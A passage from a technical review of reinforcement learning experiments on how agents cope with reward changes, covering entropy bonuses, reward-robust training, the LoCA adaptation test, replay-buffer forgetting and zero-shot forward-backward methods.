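When each estimate uses a single run, the agent is not rewarded for varying its route, and the detour's advantage over a random shortest route is 0.45. Pooling many runs reduces that advantage to 0.04, so even a small penalty for arriving late would make the agent prefer a random shortest route. An agent trained on single-run estimates may therefore settle on one long path, which is slower and just as easy to block.

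To measure the effect in Pusher, Ashlag and colleagues divided each batch of 32 runs into groups and estimated the entropy separately within each group. They retuned the bonus weight for every group size. With groups of four, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy, because its confidence interval included policy entropy's average success rate. They conclude that state entropy can do worse than policy entropy when runs are few, but this overlap shows only that the advantage is uncertain. Performance on the original task hardly changed with group size, so a designer who tested only that task would miss the problem.

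The group-size experiment blocked a path rather than moving the goal, and the effect could be quite different with a moved goal. In the 2×6 grid, the goal could move to any of the 11 squares other than the start. The fixed detour crosses ten of these squares, while every shortest route crosses six. An agent that cannot see the goal would therefore find a randomly moved goal more often by taking the fixed detour, even though the detour does badly against obstacles.

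### Noise and penalties on the usual path

Gadot and colleagues tested their method on random problems with five actions and 5, 10 or 15 states. They trained one policy against reward changes limited by a single ℓ2 budget shared across states, as their method does, and another against changes with a separate ℓ2 limit for each state. They then drew 1,000 changed rewards from a Gaussian distribution centred on the nominal reward, with correlated errors, and averaged each policy's returns over the worst 5%. The policy trained with the shared budget had a higher average and was less sensitive to the choice of ε.

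This test suits the shared budget almost by construction. Under Gaussian errors, a fixed policy's return is itself Gaussian. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the average over the worst 5% is

Σ d(s)r(s) − 2.06σ‖d‖2

which is the worst-case return for a shared ℓ2 budget of 2.06σ. The errors in the experiment were correlated, so the match is not exact, but the shared-budget policy was still training on something close to the test score. The result is good evidence against separate limits when errors affect the whole reward function at once.

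This test reveals little about rare states, even though it adds noise to the reward in every state. Under the home policy in the four-state example, if the noise were independent and equal in size across states, state 1 would contribute about 91% of the variance in return and state 4 would contribute 0.02%.

For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues used two standard control tasks and changed the size of a penalty range between training and testing. They compared their method with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common learning algorithm, and with domain randomisation, which varies the reward during training. They ran each method with ten random seeds and report that theirs did best when the range was far from its training value.

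In Mountain Car, a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. The penalty applied to the strength of the engine's push, not to any part of the track. A push of strength a reduced the reward by 0.1a², and by another 0.5a² if its size was within a range, which was 1 in training and varied from 0 to 2 in testing. In the standard version of the task, pushes lie between −1 and 1, so the training penalty already covers all of them. Raising the range above 1 changes nothing, and lowering it only removes penalties. At a range of 0.5, for example, a push of 0.8 is penalized by 0.064 instead of 0.384. If Gadot and colleagues kept the standard limits, no policy could lose return in this test, so the results cannot show protection against losses.

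The Ant task is more informative. A four-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and receives a penalty of y² per step when its sideways position y is within a band around the centre line. The band extended 1 unit to each side in training and up to 4 in testing. A robot that runs along the centre line receives no penalty at any width, because y is zero there. A robot that has learned to run just outside the training band, at y = 1.5, receives no penalty in training but loses 2.25 per step once the band widens to 4. The wider band therefore penalises the second robot on its usual path, but the first only in places it rarely visits. Which case the experiment tested depends on where the trained robots ran.

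Gadot and colleagues' method beat PPO under the changed penalties, but it also beat PPO on the nominal reward, which they attribute to a general benefit of regularisation. Some of its lead under the changed penalties may have carried over from the nominal reward, so its higher scores do not necessarily mean that it lost less return when the penalties changed. Subtracting each method's nominal return first would give a fairer measure of robustness.

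The comparison with domain randomisation raises a similar doubt. Domain randomisation sampled its training rewards uniformly from the range of test perturbations, an advantage that Gadot and colleagues acknowledge. Because return is linear in the reward, training a single policy on randomly drawn rewards amounts to training it on their average. With perfect training, that policy would have the highest average return over the sampled rewards. Another method could beat it at some perturbation widths, but if it did so at most of them, that would suggest the domain randomisation policy was poorly trained.

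### Worst-case rewards drawn square by square

Brekelmans and colleagues used their grid world with the pill and the water to illustrate their theorem, not to score a frozen agent under a new reward. For each trained policy, they coloured every move on every square by how much the adversary would change the reward for that move. They also checked that the agent would be indifferent between its moves under the worst-case reward, as the theory predicts for an optimal policy.

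The policy-entropy adversary is local, so the amount it can cut the reward in a square doesn't depend on how often the agent visits that square. With four moves available, the largest cut to the reward for a move can reach α ln 4, or about 1.39α.

The pill is the agent's goal, and removing it cuts 5 from the reward for the move that collects it. By the same limit, the uncertainty set includes this cut only if α is above about 3.6, even when the rewards for the other three moves can rise by any amount. That bonus is very strong for a task whose main reward is 5, and it would make the agent's moves much more random.

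### A bonus for going backwards and a moved target

A reward change in rare states can do far more damage if it is present during training. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on a faulty reward and evaluated them on the original one. In four tasks where robots should run forwards, they added about 3 to the reward at every step where it was zero or negative, mostly steps where the robot makes no progress or moves backwards. A robot that already runs well seldom takes such steps, so the addition would barely affect its return if its policy were frozen. But a robot that trains with the addition can learn to seek those steps out.

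Liu and colleagues tested a way to make entropy-regularised training more robust by removing potential-based shaping from the reward. This shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel along a run, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Under an uncertainty set based on raw reward differences, such changes count as large even though they do not affect which policy is best.

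For the four running tasks, the table gives average returns under the original reward. In the fifth task, Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The agents trained with the correct reward and the target was moved by 0.1 at test time, so the last row gives average returns for the new target.

| Task | Entropy bonus, no change | Entropy bonus, changed reward | Shaping removed, no change | Shaping removed, changed reward |
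|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 1,187 | 3,215 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | −260 | 3,386 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | −314 | 1,626 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 379 | 506 | 446 |
| Reacher | −5.98 | −6.05 | −4.88 | −5.85 |

The faulty reward ruined two of the four running tasks for both methods. Liu and colleagues say that their method degrades less as the reward change grows, but it lost less return than the standard method only in Hopper and Humanoid. In Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher, it started higher and fell further, though it still had the higher return in every row. In Reacher, it lost 0.97 when the target moved, compared with 0.07 for the standard method.

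The Reacher test follows Ashlag and colleagues' idea of moving the goal for a frozen policy, but it does not test broad exploration because none of these agents had a state-entropy bonus. With five seeds, the difference after the move is also too small to interpret (95% confidence intervals of −6.05 ± 2.22 and −5.85 ± 0.90). The losses may be small because Reacher's standard input includes the target's coordinates, so a policy that has learned to use them can follow the target to its new position.

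## Experiments on relearning after a local reward change

An agent that keeps learning after its reward changes can recover, but it must first experience the new reward and then revise its decisions elsewhere. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test isolates the second step by placing the agent directly in the region where the reward has changed. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced the test in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it and ran it on more systems in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022).

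### The test phase by phase

Only two places in the environment, T1 and T2, give a reward, and reaching either one ends the run. A zone around T1 has a one-way boundary, so an agent that enters it cannot leave before the run ends.

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training runs start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

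The agent gets no signal that the reward has changed. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause its learning and measure its average return on runs that start from states throughout the environment. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. It fails if it does so only in Phase 1. If it never masters Phase 1, Wan and colleagues draw no conclusion. Phase 3, where training runs also start throughout the environment, helps explain failures. An agent that still does badly after this training may be unable to learn the new task, or may have stopped exploring.

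Changing the reward at only one place changes the best action almost everywhere. In a grid version of the test, the discount factor is 0.97, so a delay of 23 steps halves the value of a reward. Before the change, the agent should head for T1 unless T2 is at least 23 steps closer. Afterwards, it should head for T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps closer. An agent midway between the two should therefore turn round, although it has seen nothing new at its own location or at T2.

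Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values directly from experience, updates values only along the paths it takes. In Phase 2 those paths never leave the zone, so when tested from outside, it still heads for T1 and collects a reward of 1 when it could have had 2. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next state and reward after each action. By simulating paths it is not currently taking, it can combine the new reward at T1 with what it has already learned about T2 and the routes there.

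The design comes from behavioural neuroscience, where researchers use similar tests to find out whether rodents and people plan with an internal model of their surroundings. Wan and colleagues cite a 2011 study of people by Nathaniel Daw and others as an inspiration.

In LoCA, the reward changes at a place that the agent visited often in Phase 1. The neglected states are those outside the zone. The agent never enters them during Phase 2 but still has to know about them. The test does not measure how long an agent would take to discover a change in a state it seldom enters.

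### Results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

MuZero learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it with an earlier scoring rule based only on Phase 3. They recorded the share of test runs that reached T2 within a time limit, and added up the shortfall from 100% over the course of training to get a score they call LoCA regret. An agent that had fully adapted in Phase 2 would score 0. According to Wan and colleagues, the test showed that MuZero could not adapt effectively to a local reward change, even on simple tasks. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, and its meta-reviewer concluded that MuZero does not make optimal use of its model.

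Wan and colleagues replaced this score with the pass-or-fail rule because the amount of retraining in Phase 3 also depends on how well the agent explores and how it represents states. They tested PlaNet, another system that plans with a learned world model, and its successor DreamerV2 on a version of Reacher. In this task, a simulated arm moves its tip to a target. The agents received 64-by-64-pixel images, and T1 and T2 were fixed targets in opposite corners.

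Neither system adapted in Phase 2, which Wan and colleagues show with learning curves rather than a table of scores. They report that in Phase 3, agents that kept their old data never got above 80% of the best return, whatever the settings, even though training runs could again start anywhere. DreamerV2 still went to the worse target after much longer training.

These results date from 2020 to 2022, and the three systems from 2019 and 2020, so they are not evidence about current world models.

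### Plans built on old values

An accurate world model does not help an agent that plans with it incorrectly. Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-based agents on a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three learned the Phase 1 task about equally fast, but only one adapted in Phase 2.

The successful agent predicted one step ahead. After each step, it picked one state at random from the whole grid and updated that state's value with the Bellman recursion, using its estimates of rewards and transition probabilities. Repeated updates spread the effect of the lower reward outwards from T1, one neighbour at a time, until the values of distant states favour T2.

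Another agent used the same model and recursion but updated only the value of the state it was in. It was always in the zone in Phase 2, so the values of all states outside stayed at their Phase 1 levels. In tests from outside, it mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, less than Sarsa(λ)'s reward of 1. The old values probably led it towards the zone until it looked one step ahead, found the new low value inside and turned back, after which the old values led it towards the zone again.

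The remaining agent picked states at random, but its model predicted two steps ahead from the current state and the first action. The second action was not an input, so the predictions depended on what the agent usually did next, which by the end of Phase 1 was to continue towards T1. These predictions did not change outside the zone during Phase 2, so the agent could not correctly predict the result of turning towards T2.

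Wan and colleagues believe that outdated value targets partly explain MuZero's result. MuZero searches only a few steps ahead (five in its Atari version) and relies on value estimates beyond that. It calculates the training targets for those estimates when it visits each state, then saves them with the experience. When it replays experience from outside the zone in Phase 2, it therefore trains on targets calculated when T1 was worth 4.

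### Old samples interfere, but deleting them causes forgetting

PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a more basic problem, because their world models were wrong. Both train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Wan and colleagues tested agents that kept this buffer at the start of Phase 2 and agents that emptied it and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. With the old buffer, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1. With the refilled buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. A neural network uses many of the same weights for all states, so training it on one region can ruin its predictions elsewhere, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

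Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. At the end of Phase 2, DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. If a model predicts the average of its training samples, 2.5 corresponds to an even mix of old samples with a reward of 4 and new ones with a reward of 1. This prediction is high enough to keep the agent going to T1, the wrong target, because T2 is worth 2. Ignoring differences in distance, the agent would switch to T2 only once old samples made up less than a third of those from T1. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted about 1 at T1 but no longer predicted the reward at T2.

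A buffer size between these extremes can work for a while. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested Deep Dyna-Q, a simple agent that learns action values from the predictions of a neural world model. They used an 8-by-8 grid and ran Phase 1 for 300,000 steps and Phase 2 for 1.5 million. With buffers of 900,000 and 1.8 million samples, the agent came close to the best return in Phase 2 and then got worse.

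They attribute the decline to the removal of Phase 1 samples. This explanation fits the smaller buffer, which had no Phase 1 samples left after 900,000 steps of Phase 2. But the larger buffer never removed any, because it had room for every sample from both phases. The share of Phase 1 samples in it did fall to a sixth, which probably left the model with too little training on the rest of the grid. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this bias towards the most plentiful samples as a separate problem, which remains even if the buffer keeps all the right data.

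Models that share less between states are less prone to forgetting. Wan and colleagues built a linear agent for Mountain Car whose features each cover a small patch of states, so learning in one patch barely affects the others. The agent came close to the best return in Phase 2, even when half of the car's moves were random. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks, no buffer size they tried produced a good policy.

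The linear agent could also do well in Phase 2 without adapting to the reward change. With 10% random actions, most runs had learned only to go to T2, which was the worse target in Phase 1 and the better one in Phase 2. To rule out such cases, the test also requires good performance in Phase 1. The best settings used at least 50% random actions.

### Deleting only the old samples near new ones

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed how the buffer chooses which samples to delete. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full, wherever that sample came from. Their local-forgetting buffer works as follows:

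1. At the start of training, the agent takes random actions and trains a network that assigns coordinates to each state. States one action apart get nearby coordinates, and other states get distant ones.
2. When a new sample arrives, the agent finds every stored sample whose coordinates lie within a set distance.
3. If the number of these neighbours has reached a limit, the agent deletes the oldest of them.
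4. It then adds the new sample.

In Phase 2, new samples therefore replace only the old samples from the zone. The 8-by-8 grid has 256 combinations of square and direction, and the buffer held about 25,600 samples, or about 100 for each combination. The zone covers four squares, so it accounts for at most 1,600 outdated samples.

With this buffer, Deep Dyna-Q came close to the best return in Phase 2 on both the grid and Mountain Car while storing far fewer samples. On the grid, the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million samples, about 70 times as many as this one. In Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 samples with local forgetting and 4.5 million without.

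PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead blanked out only the outdated reward, so the model could still learn how the arm moves from the rest of the step. Both systems then came close to the best return in Phase 2, and DreamerV2 predicted about 1 for T1, the correct value.

Reservoir sampling, a common method that keeps a random selection of everything the agent has seen, did not work in Mountain Car. The selection still contains outdated rewards, and samples from the zone take up a growing share of it as Phase 2 goes on.

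Local forgetting also has limits. Its coordinates come from the early random actions and stay fixed, so those actions have to reach most of the environment. The agent also has to compare each new sample with the whole buffer. On Reacher, a target was only about 25 actions away on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require better planning.

Rarely visited states are difficult mainly because the agent replaces old samples only in states it visits. Suppose the buffer holds 100 samples from a state, and the agent has a 1% chance of landing there at each step. If the reward there changes, the agent needs about 10,000 steps on average to replace all 100 samples.

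### Separate models for separate regions

Alver and colleagues divide the world model itself. Their agent first explores at random and groups states by their rewards. In the LoCA tests, this consistently produced three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. In the simplest version, each group has its own buffer and neural network. The agent trains all three networks on equal numbers of samples, so plentiful experience in one region does not crowd out experience from the others.

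To detect a change, the agent trains a classifier on real rewards and on artificial ones it never received. The classifier flags a reward of 1 at T1 as abnormal. The agent then empties T1's buffer and retrains only T1's network, while still updating its action values with predictions from all three networks. The networks for T2 and the rest of the environment don't change, so they cannot forget anything.

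The simplest version used three times as much memory and running time as an ordinary agent. Another version, which has one network and one buffer with a separate output layer for each group's rewards, used about as much of both as an ordinary agent. After a change, it retrains only the affected output layer.

Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting when Alver and colleagues used them in Deep Dyna-Q. The version that needs fewer resources also did so in PlaNet and Dreamer. They show these gains in learning curves but do not state how many times faster their agents adapted. The results were similar when they added noise to all rewards, and when they also made the zone slippery in Phase 2.

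Grouping states by reward suits LoCA well because the changed region is exactly one of the groups. Goal relocation would be a harder test, because a new goal on an ordinary square would fall in the group that covers everything else. The agent would empty that group's buffer and retrain its reward predictions on samples from around the new goal. It could then forget the rewards across most of the environment, which is what separate models are meant to prevent. Alver and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs good initial exploration and a good measure of which states are similar.

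### When reward sizes change everywhere

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested a reward change that agents could encounter almost anywhere. Their agents learned to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes, the reward for moving changed from −0.0001 to −0.1, the reward for hitting an obstacle from −10 to −1, and the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1. Training continued throughout, with no restriction on where the agents could go.

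The experiments covered three standard algorithms that have no world model. DQN learns action values from a replay buffer, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent experience. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs, and an adaptation score from 0 to 1. The score combines success before the change, after it, and at the end, minus a penalty for slow recovery.

| Algorithm | Success before | Average success after | Lowest success after | Success at the end | Adaptation score |
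|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.958 | 0.747 | 0.456 | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| A2C | 0.813 | 0.626 | 0.532 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| PPO | 0.734 | 0.679 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.544 |

The declines came from further learning under the new rewards. Only the rewards changed, so a frozen policy would have reached the target just as often. DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.594, compared with 0.687 when the rewards stayed the same. Since the first 250 episodes were identical, its success rate over the last 150 must have been about 25 percentage points lower.

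An agent can adapt well and still have a lower success rate. If standing still carries no penalty, the total penalty for a journey of more than about ten steps now exceeds the reward at the target, and the best policy from far away is to stay put. Average return under the new rewards would show whether the agents had failed or had learned to avoid long journeys.

PPO's average success fell least, but it has the lowest adaptation score because it was less successful to begin with. Several differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

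Wibowo and colleagues also changed the starting position, the movement of the obstacles, the agent's observations and the numerical precision of its action choices, one at a time. An algorithm's score under one kind of change was a poor guide to its score under another. DQN scored higher than PPO when the obstacles began to move (0.837 against 0.386), but lower when the observations shifted by one square (0.530 against 0.733).

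The gridworld agents could gather new experience anywhere, so their recovery does not show whether they could use a reward change learned in one region to update their decisions in another. LoCA tests this directly. Its Phase 1 training runs started all over the environment, which gave agents the kind of coverage that exploration before the reward is known is meant to provide. DreamerV2 had visited both targets, yet it still overestimated T1 when it kept its old data and forgot T2 when it discarded that data. Earlier experience of a region therefore does not ensure that an agent updates correctly when the reward there changes.

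## Experiments on exploring before the reward is known

In the LoCA test, agents learned of a changed reward only by experiencing it. In other experiments, an agent first explores without any reward, and the experimenters then introduce one, either as a function that the agent can evaluate on any state or as numbers that it receives as it acts. How the agent can use the new reward depends on what it keeps from exploring.

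| What the agent keeps | How it uses the new reward | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that visits many states | Starts from this policy and learns by trial and error | It still has to come across the reward |
| A model of the world | Works out which actions lead to the reward | The model is poor where experience is thin |
| Stored experience | Fills in the new reward at every stored step and trains on the result | It needs the reward function, and missing states stay missing |

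Filling in new rewards, known as relabelling, avoids a problem that agents had in LoCA. Outdated samples from a rarely visited state can take a long time to replace, but an agent that has the new reward function can correct all their rewards at once.

### A better starting policy

The Unsupervised RL Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) gave researchers a common way to test exploration as pre-training. *SEMDICE* follows its format, with 2 million steps of exploration and then 100,000 steps of training with the reward for one task. Of the 12 tasks, four involve a two-legged walker (standing, walking, running and flipping) and four a four-legged robot (standing, walking, running and jumping). In the other four, a robot arm reaches for a target, which is in a different position in each task.

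SEMDICE trains a single policy to have high state entropy. Earlier methods usually estimated entropy from a replay buffer, which holds the visits of every policy the agent has used so far. The buffer can cover the states evenly when the latest policy does not, because many narrow policies may each have visited a different part of the state space. An even buffer is useful for relabelling, but an agent that will continue training from its latest policy needs that policy to spread its visits across the states.

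To correct the mismatch, SEMDICE solves for the visit frequencies directly. Among the frequencies that some policy could produce, it finds those that maximize entropy minus a penalty for moving away from the stored data. The penalty keeps the solution unique and training stable. SEMDICE then derives the policy from these frequencies.

Across 100 runs on random problems with 20 states and four actions, only SEMDICE converged to the policy with the highest state entropy. A method that rewarded the agent for visiting states that were rare in its buffer filled the buffer almost evenly, but its final policy visited states much less evenly. Training only on data from the current policy also worked, but it needed a well-chosen learning rate and 100 times as many samples.

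The benchmark compared SEMDICE with methods from three families. Knowledge-based methods seek out states that the agent predicts badly. Data-based methods, which include SEMDICE, aim to spread visits over the states. Competence-based methods learn a set of distinguishable skills. Each method had 120 runs, with ten seeds per task.

After the 100,000 rewarded steps, SEMDICE did significantly better than all the knowledge-based methods and the other data-based ones. It did worse than CIC, a competence-based method. The paper plots these scores, combined over all tasks, but does not list them.

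CIC's lead shows that the policy with the highest state entropy is not always the best starting point. The paper suggests that CIC benefits from learning a better representation of states, which SEMDICE could also use. CIC's separate skills may also help, much as an agent that starts with both home and far available can do better than one that starts with a mixture of the two.

The link between entropy and adaptation is also less direct than SEMDICE's lead over other methods in its family suggests. On the walker, SEMDICE needed only 100,000 steps to reach a state entropy that several rivals roughly matched by the end of the 2 million steps. If state entropy alone determined how well an agent adapts, those rivals should have done about as well as SEMDICE on the walker's four tasks, but the combined scores are not enough to tell whether they did.

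The benchmark first gives agents a reward after they have explored without one, so it has no nominal reward and no policy trained on one. It therefore cannot show whether these agents adapt faster than an agent that has already mastered a similar task. The robot-arm tasks are the most similar to goal relocation, but a more direct test would train the arm on one target and then switch to another. Most of the walking and running tasks are less relevant to rare states, because an agent that moves at all probably gets some information about the reward immediately.

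### Policies computed from stored data

ExORL, a benchmark from 2022, made relabelling a standard procedure. One agent explores without reward, a program adds the rewards for a chosen task to the data it collected, and a second agent learns from that data alone. The second agent still has to train from scratch for each new reward.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning removes that training too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a strict definition in which the agent learns from a fixed set of reward-free data, then receives a reward function and must return a policy without further learning or planning.

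The leading method uses forward–backward representations. It starts from the expected discounted number of visits to each state s after the agent takes action a₀ in state s₀ and then follows its policy. This number, M(s₀, a₀, s), is the visit frequency for that start without the factor 1 − γ, so the value of the action is

Σ M(s₀, a₀, s) r(s)

The method approximates M by a product of two learned vectors, F(s₀, a₀, z)·B(s). The vector B(s) describes the state reached. F describes where the agent will go, and z is a label that identifies its policy. The value then becomes

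F(s₀, a₀, z) · Σ B(s) r(s)

If the label is z = Σ B(s) r(s), the value is F·z. The method defines the policy with label z as the one that always picks the action with the highest F·z. That policy therefore takes the best action according to its own values under r, which makes it optimal. So when the approximation is exact, the agent can select the best policy by computing one vector from the new reward. In practice, the agent replaces the sum with an average of r(s)B(s) over stored states.

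This average is where rare states cause trouble. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the reward that the selected policy actually maximises:

R(s) = B(s) · E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z

This is the formula for a least-squares fit of the new reward to the features in B, with each state weighted by its share of the data. If B has fewer dimensions than there are states, the fit can't match every reward, and it is least accurate where data is scarce.

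Suppose B represents states 1 and 2 of the running example separately but represents states 3 and 4 identically. The reward changes to (1, 0, 0, 2), under which home earns 0.72 and far earns 1.30. The fit assigns both states 3 and 4 the average of their rewards, weighted by how often each state appears in the data.

| Policy that collected the data | Fitted reward in states 3 and 4 | Home's fitted return | Far's fitted return | Policy selected | Regret |
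|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.26 | Home | 0.58 |
| Even mixture of home and far | 1.36 | 0.84 | 1.18 | Far | 0 |

In home's data, nine of every ten samples from states 3 and 4 come from state 3, so its zero reward nearly hides the reward of 2 in state 4. The agent therefore selects the wrong policy, even though it has the correct reward function and has visited state 4. Broader exploration or a B with enough dimensions to separate the two states would help, but more data from home would not, because the proportions would stay the same.

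Even with an exact B, an agent that estimates z from a sample of states estimates the contribution of rare states less accurately. In a sample of 10,000 states, a state with a 1% share appears about 100 times, so its contribution to z has a typical error of 10%. For a state with a 30.5% share, the error is 1.5%.

The learned values can also be wrong for actions missing from the data. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier attempts to limit this error by lowering the predicted values of such actions and raising those of actions in the data. This is sensible for an agent that can't collect more experience, but it also steers the agent away from unfamiliar actions, even if the new reward makes one of them the best choice.

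*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists good exploration during pre-training as a challenge for zero-shot methods. Most of these methods get their data from a separate exploration method that ignores what the zero-shot agent has yet to learn. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025), the agent's own uncertainty guides its exploration. The agent trains several versions of F on the same data and treats disagreement between their predicted values as a sign of uncertainty. It then looks for the label z whose policy has the most uncertain value and runs that policy to collect data.

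All the versions have to share one B. Otherwise, two versions could rotate F and B differently, so their vectors would differ even though they predicted the same visits.

An agent that explores this way seeks experience that would change its estimate of how well some policy does under some reward. This fits the earlier result about regret better than a bonus for even coverage, because regret can rise most in states that are easy to reach but rarely visited. Armengol Urpí and colleagues report that, on several simulated control tasks, their agent needed considerably less data than agents with other exploration methods to do well on a range of rewards. Their experiments did not test local changes to a nominal reward.

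A forward–backward agent chooses among policies that are each best for some ordinary reward. These policies can be deterministic, but hedging against an unknown reward may require a random mixture. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) add an entropy term so that the stored policies include random ones. Their agent can then search the policy labels to optimize any differentiable function of the visit frequencies, including a pure exploration objective. Another such function is return minus the ℓ2 penalty from Gadot and colleagues' formula. So in principle, a designer could wait until the data has been collected to ask for a policy that is robust to reward changes, and could try several budgets without retraining.

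### Rewards and dynamics that change together

Forward–backward methods assume that only the reward changes. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also allows the transition probabilities to differ between training and testing.

They build on successor features, an older method that represents the reward as a weighted sum of known features, φ·w. If each state has one feature that marks whether the agent is there, the weights w are the rewards in each state. For every stored policy, the agent learns the discounted sum of features it will collect, and multiplying this sum by new weights gives the policy's value under the new reward. An agent that has stored the policies home and far can immediately compute that far is better under the rewards (1, 0, 0, 2). At each step, it takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, a rule known as generalised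 policy improvement.

Nikulski and colleagues also write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of features, with weights p. Their agent learns a matrix τ for each stored policy and estimates the value of an action as pᵀτw. It can therefore update its estimate when p or w changes, although only the next step uses the new transition probabilities exactly.

The experiments tested the method on a 3×4 grid with a good exit worth 1 and a bad exit worth −1. They varied the penalty for each step and the chance that the agent moves in its chosen direction. Agents trained on at most four combinations of these settings and were then tested on 620, with the correct weights supplied each time. USFA, an earlier successor-feature method, does not take the transition probabilities as input.

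| Method | What varied in training | Average error in action values | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Step penalty and movement | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA | Step penalty and movement | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust successor features | Step penalty only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust successor features | Movement only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The agent trained with a fixed step penalty chose the best action more often than the agent trained with fixed movement rules, although its value estimates were worse. Most of the improvement over USFA therefore seems to come from knowing how the agent moves. That is useful in practice, but it provides little evidence about how agents handle reward changes. The gap between 93.6% and 86.7% is also less than one square on a grid this small.

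The step penalty applies everywhere, so the experiment did not test a reward change in a rare state. The accompanying theorem does cover one. If the transition probabilities stay the same and the agent has learned its features exactly, its regret on the scale used here is at most

2 × (largest feature size) × ‖w − w₀‖2

where w₀ is the closest reward in the library. With one feature per state, this is twice the ℓ2 size of the reward change. For the change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 2) the bound is 4, while home falls only 0.58 short of the best return. The bound is loose partly because it ignores visit frequencies, so it is the same for a state the agent could easily reach and one that is almost out of reach.

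The bound becomes looser still when the transition probabilities change. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a library containing a task whose transition probabilities differ from the new ones by up to 0.1 in total, one term of the bound alone is 18, although regret can never exceed 2.

### Exploring for too long

An agent that explores well also has to use what it learned. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, separated these two skills. Their maze was shaped like a branching tree, with 127 junctions and dead ends and a reward at one of the dead ends. Their agent learned to predict where each move would take it and whether it would find reward there.

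The agent normally chose moves it expected to be informative. At each exploratory step, it switched with probability p to reward-seeking, heading for the highest predicted reward until it reached the goal. It then explored for at least seven steps before it could switch again.

Agents with p = 0 learned the most accurate models of the maze but took a long time to reach the reward. The fastest agents had p between about 0.025 and 0.05, so they explored for an average of 20 to 40 steps before each switch, not counting the compulsory seven. Agents with higher p were slower. They followed incomplete maps of the reward, and their narrow experience gave them few chances to correct the mistakes.

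The pure explorers reliably predicted a high reward at the correct dead end, but they were slow because nothing in their behaviour made them go there. They might well have been among the fastest if Shilova and colleagues had switched them to reward-seeking at the end of training, so their slowness is no argument against exploring as preparation. Agents with high p, in contrast, were held back by their lack of experience.

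The reward never moved, so the study did not measure how well agents adapt to a new reward location. If the reward had moved to another dead end, the explorers' accurate model of the maze would still have applied, while a strongly reward-driven agent would have had a less accurate model of the routes to the new site.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the same predictive model on the recorded paths of thirsty mice in a matching maze. For mice that spread their visits more evenly, the model's internal representation matched the layout of the maze more closely. The mice chose their own paths, so this is a correlation, but it agrees with the results when the researchers set the agents' behaviour.

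### Which exploration methods adapt best

Exploration methods use many different bonuses and sources of noise, and some leave the agent better able to relearn than others. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) compares 11 methods, all built on the PPO algorithm. The agents learned a task, the environment changed without warning, and training continued. In grid worlds, for example, a different key opened the door, or lava became harmless. In a simulated walking task, the robot's thighs lengthened from 0.15 to 0.3 metres.

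NoisyNets and RE3 generally needed the fewest steps to recover. NoisyNets adds random noise to the weights of the agent's neural network, and RE3 gives a bonus for state entropy. RE3 was the only method that did well on every measure in every environment. ICM, a curiosity method that rewards surprising results of the agent's actions, often learned the original task quickly but was slow to adapt. The paper attributes the slow adaptation to ICM's narrow focus, since the changes to the environment did not depend on the agent's actions.

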